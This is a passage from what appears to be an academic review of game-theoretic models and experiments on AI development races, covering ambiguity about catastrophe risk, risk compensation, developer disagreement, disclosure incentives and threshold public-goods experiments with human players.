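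Firms that stay at the safety threshold run no risk, so they never learn whether the danger beyond it is real. If they go above it and survive for one unit of time, their expected hazard falls from 0.6 to 0.28. A race that begins because firms are unsure of the danger therefore becomes harder to stop the longer they survive.

Ambiguity aversion reverses the result. Maxmin firms act as if the hazard were 1.2, because a higher hazard never makes a plan better. This is above the higher cutoff, so they can sustain pacing, and it is no longer an equilibrium for all of them to race. They could also sustain pacing no matter how long each firm's progress stayed hidden. Under the milder smooth rule, racing is worth slightly less than pacing. This removes the reason averaging firms had to race, but it doesn't prove that firms following the smooth rule would keep pacing, because they may change their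 plans as they learn.

The direction of the effect is different when firms don't know how quickly safety research will advance. Suppose the hazard is known to be 0.6, but g is either 0.2 or 0.8, and firms must commit to a plan before they find out which. Pacing is worth 0.406 on average, compared with 0.385 for racing. But in the worst case, where safety research is slow, pacing is worth only 0.357, so maxmin firms prefer a joint race. This resembles the earlier result for developers that don't know how effective their precautions are. The example is somewhat artificial, because firms would learn something about g by watching safety research and could change their plans.

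### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous catastrophe would not slow a race to AGI if it would hit all the racers equally. Two players, such as the United States and China, each decide when to deploy AGI, and the game ends when one does. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, I the cost of deploying it, q the probability that it is safe and Z the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

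- qV − (1 − q)Z − I for the player that deploys first
- −(1 − q)Z for the other player.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)Z, is the same whether a player deploys first or comes second, so it cancels when Tan sets the two payoffs equal. A player therefore prefers deploying first to coming second whenever V is above I/q, no matter how large Z is. But deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − q)Z)/q. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose.

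Suppose q = 0.8, I = 10 and Z = 400. The suicide region then runs from V = 12.5 to V = 112.5. At V = 50, the player that deploys first expects a payoff of −50 and the other expects −80. Each player would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, but both would be better off if neither deployed.

Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. The catastrophe cancels when comparing leading with following, because someone deploys in either case, but it still matters when comparing deployment with no deployment at all. The table gives a player's payoff at V = 50 for a single decision, assuming that if both players try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

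| The player's choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −80 |
| Deploy | −50 | −65 |

Throughout the suicide region, a player's best response is to deploy if the rival deploys and to wait if the rival waits, so both deploying and both waiting are equilibria. The size of the catastrophe matters after all, because a larger Z not only widens Tan's suicide region but also extends the range of V in which waiting together is an equilibrium.

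Tan discusses a 2025 study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the players in that study choose before the race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side must expect the other to continue.

Tan's conclusion has a better argument than the comparison of leading with following, but it works only if players can move in very small time steps. Suppose both players expect safety research to eventually make deployment worthwhile. Each would want to deploy just before the other on the day that happens, then just before that, and so on back to the present. But suppose a player needs months to prepare a deployment, and q would rise from 0.8 to 0.98 in that time. Two players that wait and then compete to deploy can each expect 11.5, compared with −50 for deploying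 now, so waiting today is again an equilibrium.

In the comparison with nuclear deterrence, Tan assumes that waiting preserves peace and has a payoff of zero. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − q)Z)/q, which is the formula for the top of the suicide region, except that q is now the chance that the strike succeeds. Catastrophe therefore deters a nuclear strike but not AI deployment only because Tan assumes that a nuclear rival holds back while an AI rival deploys. Tan also accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader would take the harm from a catastrophe into account and could put safety first.

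Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in *Racing to Ruin*. The firms in their model also share the catastrophe equally. Under perfect monitoring, however, they stop at or before a definite limit, because a firm that stops can change what its rival does.

The probability of catastrophe doesn't cancel out even in Tan's own comparison. The lower end of the suicide region is I/q, because a less reliable AGI is worth less. If the players don't know whether q is 0.8 or 0.4, maxmin players act as if it is 0.4, which raises the lower end from 12.5 to 25. The upper end rises much more, from 112.5 to 625, so pessimism mainly widens the range in which the players could wait together but may fail to do so.

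This weakens Tan's claim that "warning shots" (disasters short of an existential one) would not slow the race. Such a disaster would probably lower people's estimates of q, and might also persuade each player that its rival was now more likely to wait.

The loss from a catastrophe also affects whether a player wants to deploy first when it thinks the two systems differ in safety. Suppose a player gives its own system an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 per cent. Deploying first then has an extra benefit of 0.1 × 400 = 40, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This exceeds the cost of deploying, so the player would rather deploy first even if a safe AGI were worth nothing to it. If it instead gave its rival's system a 90 per cent chance of being safe, it would prefer to be second unless V was above 62.5. A larger catastrophe can therefore speed up or slow down the race, depending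 on whose system each player thinks is safer.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. A regulator could make players post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy a system without an independent safety certificate, or the winner could share its prize with the loser. To make players wait until deployment is worthwhile for both together, the bond would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if the catastrophe were global ruin. If the winner shared its prize instead, the loser would have to receive about 47 per cent of it, using the numbers above.

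If waiting together is already an equilibrium, less may be enough. If a player at V = 50 thinks its rival will wait with probability p, its expected payoff is −80(1 − p) from waiting and −50p − 65(1 − p) from deploying. It should therefore wait if p is above about 23 per cent.

### Waiting for safer technology

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first atomic test in 1945. The test went ahead anyway, partly because the Americans had feared a German bomb. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) open *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, with this story. They ask when states deploy a dangerous technology before learning how to make it safe.

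In their model, two states each have a knowledge level from 1 to 3, and in each period each state has some chance of reaching the next level. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without danger. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, both states get −1.

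Making the powerful version safer can increase the overall chance of disaster. In an example with e = 0.3, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Stafford and colleagues look at the safest equilibrium for each level of risk:

- If the powerful version has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it immediately.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind waits.
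- Above about 20 per cent, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy the weaker version, which has a 5 per cent risk.

A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 22 to 15 per cent therefore makes disaster more likely, because both states then stop waiting. The published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this effect risk compensation and notes that it can arise when competitors aren't yet deploying the riskiest technologies. Once they are, further improvements reduce the danger. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back small safety advances until they add up to a large one. They also find that the improvement needed to reduce the danger is smaller when enmity is high, since hostile states take more risks anyway.

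The effect of a close race also depends on enmity. If enmity is high and the less advanced state could win with the AI it has, that state gambles on deploying it because it has little other hope of winning. Catching up would let it deploy something equally powerful more safely, so the overall danger would fall. If enmity is moderate or the state is too weak to win, it waits while it is behind, and the danger rises if it catches up.

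The states in this model wait in order to learn how to make the technology safer. They already know the probability of disaster for every version at every level of knowledge. Suppose instead that the risk of the powerful version is either 8 or 22 per cent, with equal odds. The states can't learn which it is from a failed deployment that causes no disaster, because such failures are equally likely at either risk in this model. States that average the two risks can therefore act on 15 per cent throughout the race, unlike the racing firms that learned from survival. Both states deploy the powerful version, and by the model's rules the overall chance of disaster is about 16 per cent. Maxmin states act on 22 per cent and can wait for safer technology, which reduces the chance of disaster to about 4 per cent.

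Risk compensation can then happen even if nobody makes the technology safer. Suppose the true risk is 8 per cent, and new research shows only that it is no higher than 15 per cent. The highest risk the maxmin states consider possible falls from 22 to 15 per cent, so they stop waiting and deploy the powerful version. The overall chance of disaster rises from about 4 to about 9 per cent, although the research was correct and the technology is no more dangerous than before.

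## Developers who disagree about the risk, and what disclosure does

Physicists on the Manhattan Project disagreed about how likely an atomic bomb was to ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that Hans Bethe was convinced there was no danger, while Enrico Fermi joked that the chance was about ten per cent. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was above roughly three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". Any one model of the explosion gives a probability of either 0 or 1, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had chosen the right model.

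AI developers who don't know the risk function can disagree in the same way.

### An optimist against a pessimist

Take the worked model with w = 0.3, e = 1 and k = 1. One developer believes that D is 0.4 and the other that it is 0.6. Each knows what the other thinks but isn't persuaded. (The figures from the worked model in this section are again illustrations, not published results.)

These two developers behave the same as the earlier pair, in which one assumed the best case and the other the worst. The optimist's effort is 0.44 and the pessimist's is 0.72. Since the optimist wins 58 per cent of the time, the winner's effort averages 0.56, compared with 0.67 if both believed that D was 0.5. If D really is 0.5, disagreement raises the probability of disaster from 0.17 to 0.22, even though the two beliefs are right on average.

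Most of this increase arises because the optimist's belief lowers effort by more than the pessimist's raises it. The rest arises because the less careful developer wins more often.

The outcome is worse if each developer wrongly assumes that its rival shares its own estimate.

| What the developers believe | Efforts | Winner's average effort | Probability of disaster if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
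| Both think D is 0.5 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| One thinks 0.4, the other 0.6, and both know this | 0.44 and 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| One thinks 0.4, the other 0.6, and each assumes the other agrees | 0.17 and 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Developers can therefore make the race safer by telling each other what they believe, even if neither changes its mind. The pessimist becomes less careful when it learns that its rival is an optimist, but the optimist becomes more careful, and the optimist is more likely to win.

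A developer who overestimates the risk can also make disaster less likely. If D is really 0.4, the probability of disaster is 0.18 when the two developers disagree and 0.33 when both know the true value.

Developers may disagree about precautions instead. Suppose D = 0.5 and one developer, the believer, thinks k is 1, while the other, the sceptic, thinks it is 0.4. The believer makes an effort of 0.33, the sceptic makes none, and the sceptic wins 60 per cent of the time. If the two values of k are equally likely, the probability of disaster is 0.45, compared with 0.42 if both developers use the average of the two values.

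*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* also considers developers who know each other's beliefs and disagree about how much safety a given amount of computing power provides. The developer that thinks it provides less is the more safety-conscious one, because a system with no safety spending is certain to cause a disaster in this model, and a developer that doubts its precautions has to take more of them. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two beliefs are far enough apart, giving cheap computing power to the safety-conscious developer is better than giving it to its rival. But if that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes disaster more likely. These findings come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameter values, not from proofs.

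Little other work addresses differing beliefs in AI races. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019), Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed a research programme that would include such differences. They expected teams that underestimate the risk to skip precautions more often, and warned that overestimates could lead to overregulation. However, their preliminary model gives every team the same risk. So does *To regulate or not* (2019), in which a disaster harms only the player that ignored precautions.

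### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement can be dangerous even among people who aren't competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several agents, any one of whom could take an action that affects everybody, such as cooling the planet with aerosols. They all care only about the common good, and each acts if they estimate that the action's value is positive. The action then goes ahead if even one agent is optimistic enough.

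If V is the true value, N is the number of agents and F is the cumulative distribution of their independent errors, the probability that somebody acts is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose V is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent acts by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value.

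The curse is weaker in the worked example, where the optimistic developer doesn't decide alone. That developer wins the race only 58 per cent of the time, and it is more careful because its rival is cautious.

Rational agents can also correct for the curse. An agent's decision matters only if all the others have decided against acting, so it should estimate the action's value on the assumption that they have. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where the true value varies as much as the errors in the agents' estimates, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that it is a mistake to think the curse applies to all agents, however rational.

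Suppose each developer in the race privately runs a test that is equally likely to return 0.4 or 0.6, and D is the average of the two results. Rational developers choose an effort of 0.56 after a low result and 0.76 after a high one. When the results differ, D is 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 0.18, only slightly more than if both knew D. The optimist and the pessimist faced a probability of 0.22 because each treated the other's estimate as a mistake rather than as evidence.

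Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs can't disagree once their estimates are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this result helps much in practice, since people may start with different beliefs, and disagreements often survive a full exchange of information. They therefore also suggest that agents "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinions but deferring to the group when they act, for example by following a majority vote.

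The optimist and the pessimist could both gain from a common safety rule. By their own estimates, the optimist expects a payoff of 0.45 from the race and the pessimist expects 0.35. If a regulator required full effort from both, each would expect 0.50, so they could agree on this rule while still disagreeing about the danger. The optimist would reject a compromise that required an effort of 0.67, because its expected payoff would fall to 0.43. It would lose its speed advantage and, in its view, gain too little safety in return. It would accept a common rule only if the required effort was at least 0.77.

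Deferring to the group can also prevent useful actions. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied majority opinion. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urns and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, presumably against the judgement of most colleagues who had access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. However, the historical record is a poor guide to extinction, because nobody would be left to record a unilateral action that killed everyone.

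A player that distrusts its rival's system has an extra reason to deploy first, called the saviour premium. Tan treats this as an instance of the unilateralist's curse, but the resemblance is loose because Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value no matter who takes it.

### When the least careful developer sets the risk

The curse returns in full if any developer can cause the disaster, not just the winner. Polborn, who also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studies this case. Each of N players chooses x, how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. A catastrophe happens if the highest x reaches an unknown threshold, and all players hold the same belief about where that threshold is. Otherwise, they compete in a Tullock contest, where α measures how much loosening restraints helps a player win. Each player loses 1 in a catastrophe and gains π from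 winning, where π can differ between players.

A player whose x is below the highest chosen reduces its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x (leaving aside random choices). Whether a given x can be an equilibrium depends only on whether the player who values winning most would want to choose a higher one, however cautious the others are. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to abandon all restraint.

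In Polborn's example, the probability of catastrophe is γx, where γ is how dangerous the technology is. In the safest equilibrium it equals

1/[1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N − 1)απ)],

where π is the most reckless player's value. If there are two players and this value is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the probability is 7 per cent when α is 3 and 42 per cent when α is 30. With five players it is about 4 and 32 per cent. More competitors make the race safer here because a small loosening of restraints is less likely to decide who wins.

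If the players disagreed about γ, by the same reasoning the most optimistic one would determine x for everyone, other things being equal. If that player thought γ was half its true value, it would accept an x twice as high, and the others would follow. With two players and α = 3, the probability of catastrophe would double to 13 per cent, however worried the other player was.

### Revealing the true risk function

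Polborn's formula for the probability of catastrophe doesn't include the danger, γ. If the technology is twice as dangerous, players loosen their restraints half as far, so the probability stays the same. If players who had been averaging over several values of γ learned the true one, they would therefore change their behaviour but not the average probability of catastrophe, unless the technology was so safe that they dropped all restraint.

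The worked model gives a similar result. When developers average over the possible values of D and think 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, the average probability of disaster is 0.17. If they learn D before choosing their effort, they lower it to 0.17 when D is 0.4 and raise it to 1 when D is 0.6. The probability of disaster is then 0.33 or 0, which again averages 0.17.

The equilibrium condition, which is q′/q = 0.6 with these numbers, explains why. It makes the chance of survival, q, equal to q′/0.6. For a straight-line survival function, the slope q′ is Dk at every level of effort. Developers who don't know the function act on the average slope, and those who do know it act on whichever slope is the true one, so the chance of survival is the same on average either way.

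This no longer holds when effort reaches one of its limits. Suppose D = 0.5 and k is either 0.4 or 1. Averaging developers choose an effort of 0.24, and the average probability of disaster is 0.42. If they learn that k is 1, they choose 0.67 and the probability is 0.17. If they learn that k is 0.4, the equation gives a negative effort and a 0.67 probability of disaster, but effort can't fall below zero, so the probability is only 0.50. Disclosure therefore lowers the average to 0.33, because learning that k is 1 raises effort a lot, while learning that k is 0.4 can lower it only from 0.24 to zero.

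The upper limit on effort has the opposite effect. If D is 0.5 or 0.7 and k is 1, averaging developers act as if D were 0.6, make full effort and run no risk. If they learn that D is 0.7, they can't increase their effort because it is already at the limit, but if they learn that D is 0.5, they cut it to 0.67. Disclosure therefore raises the average probability of disaster from 0 to 0.08.

The table adds cases where the risk function is not a straight line. In the rows with a, the probability of disaster is D × exp(−as), where a again measures how quickly precautions work. All values in a row are equally likely.

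| What developers don't know | Average probability of disaster if it stays unknown | If they learn it before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| D is 0.4 or 0.6 (k = 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| D is 0.5 or 0.7 (k = 1) | 0 | 0.08 |
| k is 0.4 or 1 (D = 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| D is 0.4 or 0.6 (a = 3) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| a is 1 or 3 (D = 0.5) | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| a is 3 or 10 (D = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Threshold anywhere from 0 to 1 (D = 0.5) | 0.17 | 0 to 0.08 |

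The result for baseline danger doesn't depend much on the probability of disaster being linear in s. With the exponential curve, developers adjust their effort until that probability is 0.17 whatever D is, as in Polborn's example. If the probability is instead D(1 − s)², disclosure raises its average slightly, from 0.135 to 0.138.

The result for effectiveness depends heavily on the choice of curve. Disclosure had a large benefit because effort reached its lower limit, which doesn't happen with the exponential curve in these examples. With that curve, disclosure does a little harm in one case and a little good in the other.

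Revealing a threshold helps most, because developers can then make exactly the effort needed. The table gives a range because developers may still give up if the threshold is above about 0.83.

This all assumes that developers agreed on an average before they learned the truth. If they had disagreed about whether D was 0.4 or 0.6, disclosure would lower the average probability of disaster from 0.22 to 0.17, but they could get the same benefit without new research by agreeing to act on 0.5. Maxmin developers were already making full effort, so disclosing D would raise their average probability of disaster from 0 to 0.17. Disclosing k would lower it from 0.50 to 0.33.

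### Who gains from sharing a finding

Suppose one developer has tested the technology and knows whether D is 0.4 or 0.6. Its rival knows about the test but not the result. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff if it proves the result to its rival, and if it says nothing and the rival draws no conclusion from the silence. The last two rows give the same payoffs for a test of k, with D = 0.5.

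| Result | Says nothing | Proves it to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| D is 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| D is 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| k is 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| k is 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

A developer in a race wants its rival to be careful, so it gains by sharing evidence that the technology is dangerous or that precautions work, and by hiding evidence that the technology is safe or that precautions fail.

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* describes how firms in ordinary research hide their dead ends because they benefit when competitors work in the wrong direction. Those competitors then waste time on projects that another firm has already found fruitless. A safety method that doesn't work is a dead end of this kind.

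Secrecy may not last, though, because a rival that knows the developer could prove a high D will conclude from the developer's silence that D is low. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a related problem in games between an attacker and a defender. In some of these games, an AI with private information leaves the defender worse off than having no AI. The AI would do better to commit to silence in advance, but without that commitment it has an incentive to disclose what it learns.

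A developer also can't rely on warning its rival without proof, because it can gain by exaggerating the risk. If D is 0.4 and the developer persuades its rival that D is 0.6, the developer's expected payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.52. The rival therefore has good reason to ignore any warning it can't check.

Developers also have the opposite incentive, to hide danger, because good results on capability help to sell a model, whereas reports of risk could lead to lawsuits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies reveal less about their models' risks than about their capabilities, and scored 32 per cent on disclosure of risks. Only 4 of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies also describe their safety measures in general terms without publishing evaluations of how well they work. Such evaluations would provide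 information about k in the worked model, where sharing that information reduced the danger considerably.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms look for more information about risks if they can keep quiet about unfavourable results. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know, but voluntary disclosure may be better overall because firms learn more. The difference disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes and is indifferent about revealing the risk. This doesn't hold for a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

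Several proposals are meant to make disclosure less damaging to the company. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal safe harbours for those who report a danger before they have a remedy, and different levels of detail for different audiences. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers letting outside evaluators report their findings privately, which may make developers more willing to give them access. But private findings put less pressure on a company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies have stronger incentives to follow good practice when their risk assessments are public and verified.

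In the worked model, the race becomes safer only if rivals see the findings, so a private report to the company or its regulator isn't enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Nvidia had committed to notifying other developers of severe hazards, though not government authorities. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so it has less reason than a direct competitor to hide what it finds. The findings also have to be about the danger, because news of faster progress can make the race less safe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a company might start racing if it noticed competitors putting more computing power into AI research.

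## What people do in experiments with unknown risks

The models assume that developers work out the odds and respond to their rivals correctly, which experiments can test. Two recent experiments put people in an AI race, but players in both knew exactly how their choices affected the risk. The best evidence on unknown risks comes from games about climate change, in which group members must together give up enough money to avert a loss that would hit them all.

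### Unknown thresholds and unknown damage

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran a game of this kind with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each player lost a further sum in a "catastrophe". Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution of their own, but neither was binding.

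Ten groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15 per player. The others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. Every value in a range was equally likely, and a computerised wheel picked one after the players had bought their chips.

| What players didn't know | Average number of chips per group | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
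| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 avoided catastrophe |
| The damage | 155.5 | 10 avoided catastrophe |
| The threshold | 77.2 | Catastrophe certain in 9, 93% likely in 1 |
| Both | 79.9 | Catastrophe certain in 7, 80 to 91% likely in 3 |

Not knowing the damage made no significant difference, but not knowing the threshold was ruinous. The threshold matters because it determines whether one player's chips can prevent the catastrophe. Suppose it is 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The tenth can prevent the catastrophe by buying 15 chips for €6. If she buys none, she saves the €6 but loses €15, so she gains by contributing. She wouldn't gain if the others had bought nothing, because she could not reach 150 alone. The players therefore face a coordination problem, with one good equilibrium and one bad one. Barrett had argued in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in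 this situation fear of the threshold can enforce a climate treaty without any other penalty.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it, or €0.20 including the payment that every chip brings. Once she has used up her cheap chips, the next one costs €1, so she would lose €0.80 by buying it, although the ten players together would gain €2 from it. This is a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated. Each player would finish with €30 if all ten bought every chip they could, but with only €16 if they all followed their own interest and bought none.

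The players knew the odds, so they faced risk rather than ambiguity, and a dislike of uncertainty isn't needed to explain the collapse. For a player who averages over the possible thresholds, the danger falls gradually as the group buys more chips, and her own share is never decisive. Averaging over the possible losses gives €15 again. Both results therefore fit the averaging result, and Barrett and Dannenberg found that players' aversion to risk had no discernible effect on their behavior.

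In the worked model, two developers who know that the threshold is 0.9 may both make enough effort or both make none. The model doesn't determine which will happen, but the experiment helps answer that question. When the threshold was known, 18 of the 20 groups reached the good outcome after exchanging proposals and pledges, and in each of the other two a single player broke a pledge. When the threshold was unknown, most players contributed less than they had pledged.

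### How narrow the uncertainty must be

The arithmetic of a single chip implies a limit on how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, one more chip reduces the expected loss by €15/R. Adding the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip is worth buying only if

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1,

which means that R can be at most 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* with 500 students, assigning ten groups to each of five threshold ranges. The average threshold was 150 in every range.

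| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, where the theory predicted it would. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which means the new evidence is in the middle three rows.

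Research that halves the uncertainty may therefore achieve nothing if the remaining range is still too wide. Timing may matter too. Players in this game chose only once, under fixed uncertainty, whereas scientists usually narrow a range after people have begun to act on it.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the more realistic order with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 in each of ten rounds. The threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning improved cooperation, and not reliably. Groups that have contributed too little for half the game may lack the trust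 and time to recover.

### A threshold without odds

Only one of these threshold experiments withheld the odds from participants. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, put 180 students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. They too contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds, and members of a group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money.

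Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Ten knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. For the last ten, a randomly chosen student went into another room before the game and divided 52 balls among the same 13 values however he or she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold. The players knew about this procedure, but neither they nor the experimenters knew how the student had divided the balls.

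| Threshold | Average contribution per group | Lowest and highest | Groups that gave at least €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | €121.2 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Known odds | €101.4 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 |
| Unknown odds | €83.0 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 |

Contributions were significantly lower in both uncertain treatments than with a known threshold. The evidence for an effect of ambiguity itself, which comes from comparing the last two rows, is weaker. Those two treatments had ten groups each, and contributions varied so much between groups that the €18 gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error (a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads). When Dannenberg and colleagues adjusted for each group's first proposals and first-round contributions, the gap in later rounds was about €11 and was not statistically significant. That adjustment may remove part of the effect,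 because ambiguity could have lowered the early contributions as well.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that the players were averse to ambiguity, because optimism could also have lowered contributions. A maxmin player would contribute nothing, assuming that the threshold was €240, which the group could reach only by giving up everything, and a complete optimist would do the same, assuming that the threshold was zero. Milder versions of either attitude could produce the fall. Dannenberg and colleagues cite earlier experiments on shared resources in which people who were less certain of a resource's size tended to overestimate it and take too much, which suggests that optimism may be at least part of the explanation.

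Doubts about other players seem to have mattered as well. In the questionnaire after the game, 40 per cent of players with unknown odds said that they had contributed less than planned because the others contributed little, compared with 25 per cent with known odds and 3 per cent with a known threshold. The group that ended with €26 had contributed €6 in the first round, while the one that ended with €118 had contributed €14. In both uncertain treatments, first-round contributions predicted later ones well, but proposals predicted them poorly, especially when the odds were unknown, presumably because proposals cost nothing to make.

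These games involve uncertainty about where a threshold lies. The closest evidence on uncertainty about whether precautions work comes from games without a threshold, in which each contribution brings the group a benefit of uncertain size. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, most such experiments find that people contribute less when the benefit is risky or ambiguous than when it is certain. In the worked model, pessimistic developers likewise made less effort when they didn't know how effective it would be.

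### An AI race with human players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online to play the AI race game, and 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the other company did. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

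The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment. This is the risk function of the worked model with k = 1, D as the cap and s as the share of Safe rounds. However, a setback harmed only the company that suffered it, and losers never suffered one.

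Participants knew the risk in every treatment. The instructions gave the formula and the cap, they had to pass a test on the rules, and their screens showed their current risk in every round.

The table shows expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated here from the rules, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on the risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival that is always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
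|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At a cap of 90 per cent, two companies that always chose Unsafe would lose most of what they could have earned, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The fourth column helps explain why. One Unsafe round adds little risk but is enough to win the whole prize from a cautious rival, so the race is far more decisive than the one in the worked model with w = 0.3.

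Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe more often at 10 per cent than at the higher caps. The averages and regression estimates both show this, although one figure caption states the opposite. This comparison is less secure because the researchers added the 10 per cent treatment later. South Africans made up 69 per cent of its players, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other treatments, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

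The opponent's previous choice was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In a model with no interactions between the predictors, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if they and their opponent had both just chosen Safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect disappeared, or even reversed, if the player had just chosen Unsafe. All of these findings came from searching the data after the original predictions failed, so they need to be tested on new data.

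Participants paid more attention to their rival than to the danger. If people hardly distinguish a known cap of 60 per cent from a known cap of 90 per cent, hiding which one applies may not change their choices much.

### The same race with language models

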